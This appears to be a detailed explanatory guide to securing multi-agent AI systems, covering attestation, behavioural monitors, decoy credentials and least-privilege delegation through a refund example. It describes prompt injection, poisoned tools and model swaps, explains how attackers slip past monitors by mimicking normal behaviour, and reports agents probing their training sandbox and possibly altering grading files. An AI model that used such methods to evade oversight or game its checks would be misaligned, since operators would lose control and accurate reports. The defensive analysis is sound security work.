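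| Attack | Stopped with credential checks only | Stopped with the software checks added |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |

Without the check, the model swap always succeeded because the replacement model did the job it was given and nothing looked suspicious. In the other two attacks, the models sometimes refused on their own.

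The perfect scores come from an easy test. The checks ran in the same process as the agent, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could report false values. Hardware-signed measurements would address this weakness. Their prototype also identifies the tool by its name and module, so an attacker who rewrote the function but kept the name might pass. Hashing the tool's code would address that problem.

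### Omega: measuring only what is new

A large model takes a long time to hash, so measuring everything for each request would be too slow for most uses. Bodea, Misono and colleagues built a system called Omega that avoids most of the repeated measurement (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025).

Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, a kind of trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a processor feature that shields a program or virtual machine from the rest of its host and can attest to which software was loaded. The model runs on a GPU with similar protection. Omega is designed for a hostile cloud operator who controls the host's operating system, storage and network.

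Omega measures the software in three stages:

1. When the platform starts, it measures its own components and checks the GPU's attestation report. The user verifies all this once and sets up an encrypted channel.
2. When an application first runs, Omega hashes its code, model, fine-tuned weights and policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
3. For each request, Omega hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and the user's random number in a new report.

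Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output together about 0.2 seconds. A user who needed all of these attestations would wait almost 26 seconds for the first request, but only about 0.2 seconds for a later request to the same agent.

Sharing one virtual machine also saves time. Omega starts an agent in roughly a tenth of a second, while a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds to start. Excluding the time spent on measurement, each turn of an agent's work in Omega took on average 7% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine and 36% longer than in an ordinary container.

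Bodea and colleagues also used an automated tool to prove that, under the protocol, a report passes verification only if a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that supplies its agents and models.

Omega's design uses hardware privilege levels to keep agents away from the software that measures and controls them, but the prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested lacks this separation. They also ran the tests without the measured startup. They estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the running time, which seems plausible since agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. Still, nobody has yet shown that the complete system withstands a hostile agent.

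### Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting to a filter around a private agent

Omega's user has to know which agent to approve, but an outside company might not want to reveal its agent, since the prompt may be a trade secret. Suppose the shop hires such a company to process refunds, and the company promises that a public safety filter checks every reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way for the company to prove, without revealing the agent, that the filter ran.

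The company puts the filter in an open-source wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a TEE, which measures it. The private agent loads afterwards, as data that the TEE doesn't measure. All the agent's input and output passes through the wrapper, which applies the filter. For each reply, the wrapper obtains a signed report that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the input and reply. The shop can calculate the expected measurement from the public source code and compare it with the one in the report.

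Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud service. In each of 210 trials, they changed a line of the filter's code, a byte of the report or the text of the reply, and verification caught every change. Running in the TEE made the filters and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. Each report took about a tenth of a second to create and five milliseconds to check.

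The bigger cost was the server. The TEE needs enough memory for the filter's entire runtime, including an operating system kernel, so Jin and colleagues rented a machine for $0.192 an hour. A machine that can run OpenClaw without a TEE costs $0.0104 an hour. Over a month of continuous use, the TEE machine costs about $140 and the other about $8.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe examples. A dishonest company can also study the filter's public code and practise getting harmful replies past it. Because nobody measures the agent, the wrapper has to keep the agent from running commands inside the TEE, where it might bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompt text from the company, which would rule out agents that need custom code.

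The experiments also show how hard it is to include a model in the measurement. Both the agent's model and the content filter's model ran on outside services, so the report covered the code that called them but not the models. Unlike Omega, which protects against the cloud operator, this version of Proof-of-Guardrail relies on Amazon to measure the wrapper correctly and protect the signing key.

### When the hashes match and the agent is still compromised

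A measurement describes software as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the running agent and changes its memory, the stored hash stays the same and the next report still passes. Omega explicitly doesn't defend against this. Bodea and colleagues assume that a validated component keeps behaving as measured.

More frequent checks help detect some changes. Sokolov points to Keylime, an existing system that continuously requests and checks TPM reports. These checks can reveal a new program if the operating system measures programs as they start, but they can miss code that exists only in another program's memory. Restarting the sub-agent from a clean image before each job would remove such code, and with a system like Omega the restart itself adds little overhead.

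Prompt injection doesn't change the files that attestation measures. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, agents resisted injected instructions in 52% of trials both before and after the software checks. Resistance varied by model, with two of the five never resisting and another resisting 93% of the time. Omega includes a hash of the user's request in its report, which could help an investigator establish what the user sent, but the hash doesn't show whether the text was hostile. To catch an injection in progress, a defender has to watch what the agent does.

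A matching hash also doesn't show that the approved software is safe. If the shop had tested and approved one of the malicious TanStack releases, every server running it would have passed attestation. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as Omega's protection against backdoored models, but it detects a backdoored model only if someone has substituted it for the approved one. A model that already had a back door when the shop approved it would pass.

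Agents further down the chain may escape the check. ATI's simulation attests the first agent that a request reaches and doesn't repeat the check when that agent passes the work on. So the refund agent might pass and then consult a compromised fraud-checking agent at another company. RFC 9334 describes a pattern that could cover this, called a composite device. Its example is a large network router in which each module produces evidence about itself and a main module collects it all for the verifier. An orchestrator could similarly require evidence from every agent that works on the refund. This would work only if every company in the chain could produce such evidence and was willing to share it.

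The approved values also have to be kept up to date, because each update to the agent, its prompt or its operating system produces a new hash, and a verifier with an old list will reject sound software. Leaving old versions on the list avoids this but creates a worse problem, because an attacker could reinstall a version with a known security hole and still pass the check. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a 2026 proposal for a standard format in which suppliers can send approved values to verifiers. That should make updates easier to distribute, though someone still has to decide when to withdraw an old version.

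### Checks that run inside the agent's sandbox

Logging in to the sub-agent's machine and hashing the files there avoids the expense and setup work of hardware attestation, but it is unreliable if an attacker controls the machine. The attacker could have replaced the hashing program with one that prints the approved value regardless of what is in the files.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Avalon-M1* while training teams of AI agents. The agents did programming and other tasks in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach. They had administrator rights inside it and could rewrite almost any file, including the compiler and the tests. Since the training rewarded high scores, the researchers had to make sure that agents hadn't altered the files used for grading.

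Hashing the checking tools first would be circular, because other tools in the same sandbox would calculate the hash. Uploading a clean checking program wouldn't help either, because an agent with administrator rights controls the shell that runs the program and could restore the original files during the check.

Zarov and colleagues instead make the decision outside the sandbox. Before the agents start, a server records the important files and the time each one last changed. It requests a new list before and after grading and compares the two. An agent can reset a file's modification date, but a separate change time is harder to fake because faking it requires control of the system clock, which the agents don't have.

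Even this check can fail, because tools in the sandbox still produce the list. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could hide its changes by replacing several of these tools in a coordinated way. They hadn't seen an agent do so, and a log outside the sandbox would show the commands. Agents did test the limits in other ways, for example by trying to kill the program that ran their commands. Zarov and colleagues found such probing in 25 of their training environments. In one of these, a hacking exercise, it occurred in 23 of 146 sessions.

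A sub-agent's report about its own files has no value as evidence if the sub-agent can change the tools that produce the report. Remote attestation avoids this problem because each layer measures the one above it, and the hardware signs the result with a key that the agent can't reach.

### Attacks on the hardware

If an attacker gets the signing key, they can sign a report with any measurements they like. The report then gives the verifier no more assurance than an ordinary signature would.

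In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix announced an attack that can extract these attestation keys. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, TEEs are supposed to provide confidentiality and integrity for whole virtual machines or GPUs even when an attacker controls the system around them. The attack broke these guarantees on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies behind many confidential virtual machines, including Omega's. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the extracted keys came from fully updated machines whose status was still "trusted".

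The researchers could also use the stolen keys to defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs. They ran AI workloads with no TEE protection while the verifier still received a passing report. For an agent, this means the model and the data in a supposedly protected request could be exposed.

According to SecurityWeek, an attacker using TEE.fail needs physical access to the server to attach a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment costs less than $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap, two other physical attacks on TEEs that appeared weeks earlier, targeted an older generation of memory. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix for TEE.fail.

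How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the server. The company that owns it and that company's technicians can attach a device to it, but an outsider who breaks into the shop's software over the internet can't do so when the server is in a guarded data centre. If an outside company runs the refund agent on its own hardware, attestation is now much weaker evidence that the company is running the software it claims to run.

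An attacker could also buy a genuine server unconnected to the refund, extract its key in private and use the key to sign reports for software running elsewhere. A verifier that accepts reports from any genuine chip could accept these. The shop can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from specific machines that it knows are in a data centre it trusts.

Some attacks don't require physical access. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD processors check their own low-level code that could let someone load a malicious version. When the chip maker releases a fix for such a flaw, a verifier can refuse machines that haven't installed it. Refusing those machines wouldn't have helped against TEE.fail, which worked on up-to-date machines.

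Omega's guarantees exclude physical and side-channel attacks, and Sokolov notes more generally that attestation moves trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier but doesn't remove the need for it. This is usually still an improvement for the shop, because an attacker who could previously change a file and keep signing refund reports would now also have to defeat the processor's protections.

### Which compromises attestation catches

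| Compromise | Does attestation catch it? | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies the signing key | Only if the receiver also requires a fresh report tied to the key or message | Any message that the receiver accepts on the signature alone |
| An attacker alters the agent code or operating system | Yes, if the machine measures the altered software as it loads | Changes made in memory afterwards, and reports signed with a stolen attestation key |
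| Someone replaces the model | Yes, if the hardware-signed report covers the weights | A swap at an outside model provider, or a false value from a compromised host |
| A signed tool or update contains malicious code | Only if its hash differs from the approved value | A malicious release that the shop has already approved |
| Prompt injection | No, although a change to the system prompt itself would show up | Any hostile text that the agent reads while working |

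## Watching behaviour for signs of compromise

A sub-agent that follows a hidden instruction in a customer's message would still pass remote attestation. But if the attacker wants something the shop didn't ask for, the sub-agent's actions will change, and a monitor can watch for that change.

### The signals

| Signal | In the refund example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| An action outside the task | A refund on order 80 | A list of what this job allows |
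| An unusual sequence of calls | Reading 40 customer records before one refund | Records of many normal runs |
| Contact with a new destination | A web request to an unknown address | A network log and a list of approved addresses |
| Use of a decoy credential | An attempt to log in with a fake payment password | Decoys that no real task would touch |
| Disagreement when another system repeats the work | A second agent finds that no refund is due | Extra computing, and a way to compare the answers |
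| A pattern across several agents | One agent saves customer data and another sends it out | A shared log that covers all the agents |

All of these signals depend on records the sub-agent can't edit, such as the payment system's log. The last signal may be unavailable if the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

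Written rules are enough to catch a forbidden action or destination, but to recognise an unusual sequence of actions, a monitor must first learn what is usual. *TraceAegis* (2025), for example, looks for anomalies in an agent's sequence of tool calls. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis needs labelled examples for each kind of task.

Guidance from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning such rules. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, the riskiest agents keep running during that period. Tools designed to spot odd behaviour by human users are a poor substitute because they may flag a coding agent just for running many processes at once, which is normal for it.

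### AEGIS: limits derived from the job

AEGIS, the monitor for high-performance computers in *Attestation is All You Need*, relies mainly on written rules. It works as follows:

1. Before a job starts, AEGIS prepares a profile of limits on the agent's files, network addresses, tools, running time and data transfers. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
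2. A program attached to the operating system's kernel records six kinds of request from the agent, including requests to open a file, connect to a network address or start another program.
3. Every second, AEGIS signs a summary of this activity and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and with the activity of other agents. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier reports a possible hidden channel.

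For the refund, the profile might allow one payment of at most $120 on order 81, and connections only to the order database, the payment system and the model provider.

In the tests, each attack took over an agent that held a legitimate user's credentials and made it send data out.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | What AEGIS noticed | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file | Hidden instructions in a shared data file | A forbidden file and an unapproved address | 68 bytes |
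| Shared machine | Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | A breach of the network rules | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | Hidden instructions in a tool's output | Access to a sensitive file and an attempt to send data out | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One agent left data in a shared folder and another sent it out | A forbidden file and the write-then-read pattern | 503 bytes |

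AEGIS caught each attack in all three trials. Detection took about 500 milliseconds, mostly because AEGIS sent a summary every second and the researchers started each attack about halfway between two summaries. The delay fell to 50 milliseconds when they shortened the interval to a tenth of a second, and rose to five seconds with a ten-second interval. Even the smallest leak in the table, 50 bytes, is large enough to contain a payment card number.

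In a separate simulation, the researchers tested AEGIS with parts of it removed. Without its signatures of known injections, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks and missed the compromised tool. It also caught only three when they instead removed the data-volume limits, the sensitive-file check or the comparison across agents. With only its rules about file paths, it caught none. Detecting each attack therefore depended on one specialised check, and the same team designed both the attacks and the checks. An attack the team had not thought of might not trigger any of the checks.

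The sample is also too small to establish a detection rate. A monitor that caught 37% of attacks of a given kind would catch three out of three about one time in 20. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six legitimate workflows containing 42 actions, but a monitor that wrongly flagged a third of all workflows would get through six without a false alarm about one time in 11. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but gives very little evidence of how often it would work in a real company.

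AEGIS also relies on the kernel to supply accurate records, even if hardware measurements matched when the machine started. The verifier doesn't treat anything the profile permits as a violation, so *Attestation is All You Need* recommends that a person review the profile when the stakes are high.

### Decoys

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate task requires, so an attempt to use it is strong evidence of a compromise. The idea is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026), a system that generates such credentials, lists earlier decoys such as fake user accounts, files and database records.

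Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance that an attacker who steals one credential takes a decoy and gets caught:

chance of detection = *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *m* is the number of real credentials the agent can see, *k* is the number of decoys, and *β* is the chance that the monitor misses a leaked decoy. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detection is 79%. The formula assumes the attacker picks at random, but if the agent's instructions reveal which password opens the payment system, the attacker can take that one and avoid the decoys. If the sub-agent can't see any real credentials, every credential an attacker finds there is a decoy.

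In Chauhan and Revankar's tests of single requests, decoys alone caught 30% of attacks, with no false alarms. They caught only 6% of attacks in 50 artificial conversations where the attacker extracted a secret a little at a time. A monitor that added up the estimated leakage over each conversation caught 90% of them, but an attacker could reset that total by starting a new session.

Rassul and Rashid (2026) also used decoy tools in *AgentShield*. They gave agents three, one openly named as a way to send data to an attacker's server. They also planted five fake credentials and checked every call against lists of approved bank accounts, email domains and web addresses.

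AgentShield caught 117 of 129 successful attacks (90.7%) on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini result is hard to interpret because no attacks on that model succeeded in 512 runs of another test in the same paper. On GPT-4o-mini, the approved lists raised 120 alarms and the fake tools raised 15. The fake credentials raised none in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files where such credentials would be. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs (95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate, 0% to 0.79%).

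Rassul and Rashid then wrote 48 attacks to get around the traps, some based on full knowledge of the defence. AgentShield caught all 43 that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini refused every attack. On two open models, it caught 34 of 41. The seven misses came from two gaps. One model added spaces to a bank account number, so the number no longer matched the list, and the other put stolen credentials into a field that AgentShield didn't check. Both gaps are easy to close, but the researchers wrote these attacks by hand and have yet to test attacks that a program generates and improves.

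### Repeating the work

MELON looks for signs of compromise by running the agent a second time with key data hidden and checking whether its behaviour changes. Rassul and Rashid, who compare this earlier defence with their own, report that it catches most attacks but has a false-alarm rate of 9.28% and doubles the computation required.

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) give each subtask to ten agents. Their method, SecMAS, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then keeps the answer that most resembles the others. With *m* agents, of which at most *f* are malicious, it scores each answer by its total similarity to the *m* − *f* − 2 closest answers, which is six answers for ten agents and two attackers. Two colluding attackers can send matching answers, but each of these also has to resemble five honest ones to score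 well.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 generated tasks with two malicious agents in a group of ten. Almost no attacks succeeded, even when the attacker knew the method and spent 15 rounds improving the false answers. The same attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against other ways of combining answers.

SecMAS would be expensive for a refund, because ten agents do the work of one. Its mathematical guarantee requires an honest majority, but if all ten agents read the same malicious customer message, most of them might follow it. Two answers can also have almost the same meaning but name different bank accounts. A shop should compare the account, order number and amount exactly, and let the agents only propose a refund, so that they don't pay it ten times.

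### Finding the compromised member of a group

SecMAS protects the answer but doesn't identify the compromised agent. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, try to identify it from activations, the long lists of numbers that each agent's model calculates as it writes. Their detector, AcMAS, records the activations at the end of each response and raises an alarm if they differ from the average of known legitimate runs by more than a set threshold. About 50 legitimate runs are enough to calculate the average, and the check adds about 0.2% to the model's running time.

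The tests covered prompt injection, misleading tool results and poisoned memory. AcMAS detected 92% to 95% of compromised agents, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 7%. Xu and colleagues also tested two earlier detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, which analyse the network of messages between agents. G-Safeguard did fairly well when agents took turns in fixed rounds. When agents worked at their own pace, as they do in many real systems, it did no better than chance, catching about half of the compromised agents and wrongly flagging about half of the uncompromised ones. BlindGuard did worse than G-Safeguard in both settings.

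AcMAS needs access to the model's activations, which organisations that use a model through an outside provider usually don't have. Its accuracy also drops on unfamiliar kinds of task until someone adds legitimate examples of them. Xu and colleagues leave the problem of attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) tested malicious agents on a system in which agents share internal model data instead of text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best simple statistic caught 35% of them. When the attackers kept their values at the same level as the honest agents', a filter for unusually large values rejected none of 65. A trained detector also rejected none of 65 after the attackers optimised against it.

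Detectors that look for known patterns have a similar problem. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system that writes its own detection rules from attacks it has seen. Attackers who could read those rules and had five tries at each attack got 38 of 113 previously blocked attacks through. The system could learn from those 38 only after they had succeeded.

| Detector | Compromises caught | False alarms | Against attackers who know the detector |
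|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS, from Xu and colleagues | 92% to 95% | 4% to 7% | Not tested |
| G-Safeguard, agents working in rounds | 78% to 82% | 20% to 26% | Not tested |
| G-Safeguard, agents working at their own pace | 49% to 55% | 45% to 50% | Not tested |
| Best simple statistic in *When Latent Agents Lie* | 35% | 5% | Two other detectors in the study each caught 0 of 65 |
| AgentShield, from Rassul and Rashid | 91% of successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 485 runs | 43 of 43 on GPT-4o-mini, 34 of 41 on two open models |

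These percentages come from different attacks and systems, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The gaps in the last column are typical. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations test only a fixed attack and that most published results omit the false-alarm rate.

### Why most alarms are false

The false-alarm rate matters so much because compromises are rare. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 refund jobs a day and one of them is compromised. A monitor detects 95% of compromised runs and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. On an average day it produces:

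- true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

That is about 100 false alarms for each true one, so each alarm has less than a 1% chance of being real. The monitor is still informative, because an alarm multiplies the odds of a compromise by 95 (the detection rate of 0.95 divided by the false-alarm rate of 0.01), whereas a valid signature leaves them unchanged. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 105.

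A second signal with the same accuracy helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the shop acts only on runs that both signals flag, the false-alarm rate falls to 1% of 1%, or about one run a day.

| When the shop acts | Compromised runs caught | False alarms per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one signal | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| When two independent signals agree | 90% | 1 | 47% |
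| When two signals agree, but half of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 90% | 50 | 1.8% |
| When either of two independent signals fires | 99.75% | 199 | 0.5% |

Requiring both signals to agree means missing about 10% of compromised runs instead of 5%. Acting on either signal catches nearly all compromised runs but doubles the false alarms. The third row shows how much these results depend on the signals being independent. During a holiday sale, for example, a surge in refunds could set off both a detector of unusual sequences and a detector of unusual amounts. An unusual sequence and the use of a decoy credential are a better pair, because a busy day gives the sub-agent no reason to try a fake password.

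Real second checks are often weaker than the one in this example. In *LumiMAS* (2025), a study of monitoring groups of agents, a language model reviewed the first detector's alarms and cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average. The same reduction would still leave the shop with about 40 false alarms a day. The reviewing model also misclassified some deliberate manipulation as ordinary model errors.

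AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.79%, which would mean 79 false alarms a day at the shop. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags no more than one run in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 legitimate runs in a row without an alarm. The shop normally handles that many in three days, so it could run the monitor silently for that long before letting it interrupt work.

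### Responses for weak and strong evidence

If a person spent two minutes checking each of 100 false alarms, the shop would need more than three hours of work a day to find one compromised run. Automatically ending every flagged job would fail 100 legitimate customers. A single weak alarm should therefore trigger only a minor, reversible response, such as keeping fuller logs, slowing the sub-agent or holding the payment for a few minutes.

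Holding the payment is especially useful because detectors that analyse an agent's output may raise the alarm only after irreversible damage (*SAIGuard*, 2026). A short delay is a minor inconvenience for an honest customer and gives the shop time for a second check.

That check can be computationally heavy as long as the shop runs it only on flagged jobs. Repeating all 10,000 jobs would double the computation, but repeating 100 flagged jobs adds only 1%. If the repeat check had MELON's false-alarm rate of 9.28%, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about nine of the 100 false alarms would remain. A person could review those in less than 20 minutes.

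AEGIS grades its responses by the seriousness of the violation:

| Violation | AEGIS's response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limits the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Cuts off its access to shared files |
| Severe | Suspends the job |
| Critical | Ends the job and revokes its credentials, which may take time to reach every system that accepts them |

When the shop chooses a response, it should consider both how serious the suspected problem is and how strong the evidence is. A possible theft of the whole customer database is serious even if the evidence is weak, while an agent that slightly exceeds its memory limit has certainly broken a rule but probably done no harm. The shop might pause a job on weak evidence of a large theft, since it can resume the job later, but revoke credentials only on strong evidence.

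Amazon Web Services and SANS recommend "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. Automatic suspension makes sense when a sub-agent refunds the same order twice or uses a decoy credential, because an uncompromised one would almost never do either. It makes less sense for an unusual sequence of calls, which could just mean a customer had an unusual problem.

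Removing an agent can also stop the others' work. In one test by Xu and colleagues, five specialised agents answered questions that required several steps. When G-Safeguard isolated the agents it suspected, the share of tasks on which the group gave a final answer, right or wrong, fell from 96% to 68%. AcMAS instead adjusted the suspect model's activations towards the normal average and had it write its response again. The group then gave a final answer on 96% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 5% of the time. For a payment, restarting the job with a clean agent would be safer than trusting a corrected one.

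### When a compromised agent behaves normally

A monitor can't detect a compromised sub-agent that does exactly what a sound one might have done. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attacker who uses an approved tool to email an approved contact would get past all of AgentShield's checks. A compromised sub-agent could also leak a customer's address to its usual model provider in a message of normal length. Or it could approve a $120 refund that a careful agent would have refused, on the right order and through the usual payment tool.

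A better detector can't remove this limit. For any monitor:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *D*

*D* measures how much compromised agents' observed behaviour differs from that of sound ones. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker keeps *D* at 0.02, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will catch at most 3% of compromised runs, regardless of how it analyses the data. The shop can raise *D* by recording more, such as the recipient of each payment as well as the amount, but only if the added data differs between compromised and sound agents.

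An attacker who wants to stay hidden must avoid anything that would stand out, such as issuing a $5,000 refund or copying the whole customer database. How much harm the attacker can still do depends on what the shop treats as normal. If sub-agents routinely refund any order up to $200, a compromised one can make many such refunds before anything looks unusual.

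## Giving a sub-agent only the authority its task needs

A compromised sub-agent that stays within the shop's normal limits can evade every monitor, so the shop has to make those limits narrow. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning a program gets only the permissions its job requires.

Many agents hold more authority than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined nine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Dropbox. Six requested more permissions than their advertised functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only email reading, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting emails.

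Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the authority a task needs, so the limits have to come from outside the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents each chose a more powerful tool than the job needed in more than 30% of cases.

### Three grants for one refund

Suppose the shop is deciding what to give the sub-agent that will refund $120 on order 81. It could issue any of these grants:

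| Grant | What a compromised sub-agent could do | Most it could pay out in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The company's full API key for the payment system | Refund any order for any amount, and use every other function the key opens | Whatever the payment system will release |
| Refunds of up to $200 on any order, for one hour | Refund thousands of orders | $720,000, at one request per second |
| One refund of up to $200 on order 81, for one hour | Overpay once, or pay the wrong person | $200 |

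The middle figure is 3,600 requests multiplied by $200. The real loss would probably be smaller, because many payment systems don't allow refunds larger than the original payment. If the average order cost $60, 3,600 refunds would total at most $216,000. The API key puts more at risk than either figure, because such keys often work until someone replaces them, so an attacker who copies one can still use it a month later.

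The last grant still allows $80 more than the refund requires, so the orchestrator should lower the limit from $200 to $120 and name the customer's original card as the only permitted recipient. A compromised sub-agent could then either make the refund the shop wanted or fail to make it. If the sub-agent also decides whether a refund is due, it could still pay a customer who isn't owed one, but only $120 and only once.

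In the monitoring example, one of the shop's 10,000 daily jobs was compromised. If every job had a grant like this, that compromise would cost the shop at most one refund, even if no alarm went off.

### Issuing the grant

1. Write down the actions the task needs, the resources they affect, the largest amount, the number of times and the duration. Here, the sub-agent needs to read order 81 and make one refund of at most $120 to the original card within the hour.
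2. Issue a capability token for exactly this. A capability token is a credential that states which actions its holder may take, under which limits and until when.
3. Bind the token to the sub-agent's key, so that a thief can't use a copy of the token alone.
4. State whether the sub-agent may pass its authority on, and how many times. A refund needs no further delegation, so the number is zero.
5. Have the payment system compare every request with the token, including the order number, amount and recipient.

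The first step is safer when it happens before the agent reads any text an attacker may have written. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts what a task will need and uses the prediction to set a ceiling on authority before the agent reads any files or tool output. When the agent later delegates, it proposes the sub-agent's grant, which has to fit under the ceiling. Hostile text in a file may influence the proposal, but it can't raise the ceiling, which is already set. The shop can do the same by setting the refund's limits from the staff approval and the order record before any agent reads the customer's message.

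Developers often don't check whether each tool call is authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but don't check by default whether a particular call is authorised. An agent with the refund tool could use it on any order. The check also has to run outside the sub-agent, because an attacker who controls the runtime can skip any check inside it. Some payment providers accept only an API key and can't read a narrower token, so the shop would need its own service to hold the key and check each call before passing it to the provider.

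*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent can see, restricting each step to the tools it requires, and limiting the arguments of each call, the data that comes back, and the authority that a sub-agent receives. The limit on returned data is easy to overlook. The refund sub-agent needs only the price and delivery date of order 81, but the order system might send the customer's whole record unless someone configures it to return only those two fields.

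### Limits along a delegation chain

Attenuation means narrowing a capability token when passing it on, so that the receiver never holds more authority than the giver. If *A*ₙ is the set of actions open to the agent after *n* delegations, the rule is:

*A*ₙ ⊆ *A*ₙ₋₁

A verifier can enforce this by treating each grant as a further set of limits. If *G*ᵢ is the set of actions that grant *i* permits, then:

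*A*ₙ = *G*₀ ∩ *G*₁ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ

The last agent in the chain can do only what every grant in the chain permits. Suppose the staff member approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and the orchestrator carelessly lets the sub-agent refund up to $120 on any order for a day. The sub-agent can still refund at most $120, only on order 81 and only within the hour, because the staff member's limits also apply to it.

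Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, uses this intersection, counting only unexpired permissions. This rule also helps stop a confused deputy from using its own authority on someone else's behalf. An orchestrator may have wide powers, but when it acts on a customer's request, the verifier considers only what the whole chain allows. Tallam's test software applied the rule correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam argues for the design's wider guarantees but doesn't formally prove them.

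The verifier also has to make sure that the chain is genuine. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes seven checks:

- The delegations are in the right order in time.
- The verifier trusts whoever issued each one.
- The receiver of each delegation is the giver of the next.
- Each step's permissions are a subset of the giver's.
- The request respects any extra constraints.
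- The signatures are valid, if the steps have their own signatures.
- The chain complies with local rules, such as a maximum length.

The signature check is conditional because OIDC-A doesn't require a signature on each step. Without one, the verifier has to rely on the server that assembled the chain.

Checking that one grant is a subset of another is easy with amounts and order numbers but can be hard with named permissions. Zhu and colleagues found that Outlook's "Mail.Read" permission looks like a subset of "Mail.ReadWrite" but isn't. A verifier that compared the names could approve a supposedly narrower grant that allows something the original didn't. An explicit list of permitted actions avoids this problem.

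Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *InterSAGE* that the limits on a sub-agent's authority should be in the signed credential itself, so that a badly configured policy server can't widen them later. They present a design and leave performance tests for future work.

### Who can narrow a token and who can check it

Companies commonly use OAuth, a framework in which an authorisation server issues tokens that give a program limited access to an account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) specifies how a program can trade one token for another. The orchestrator could send its own token to the server and request one with narrower access for the sub-agent. This makes every delegation visible to the server, but the server must be available each time.

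A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting a server. The issuer has a secret key *k* and uses HMAC, a hash function that also takes a key:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token number)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order 81 only")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "at most $120")

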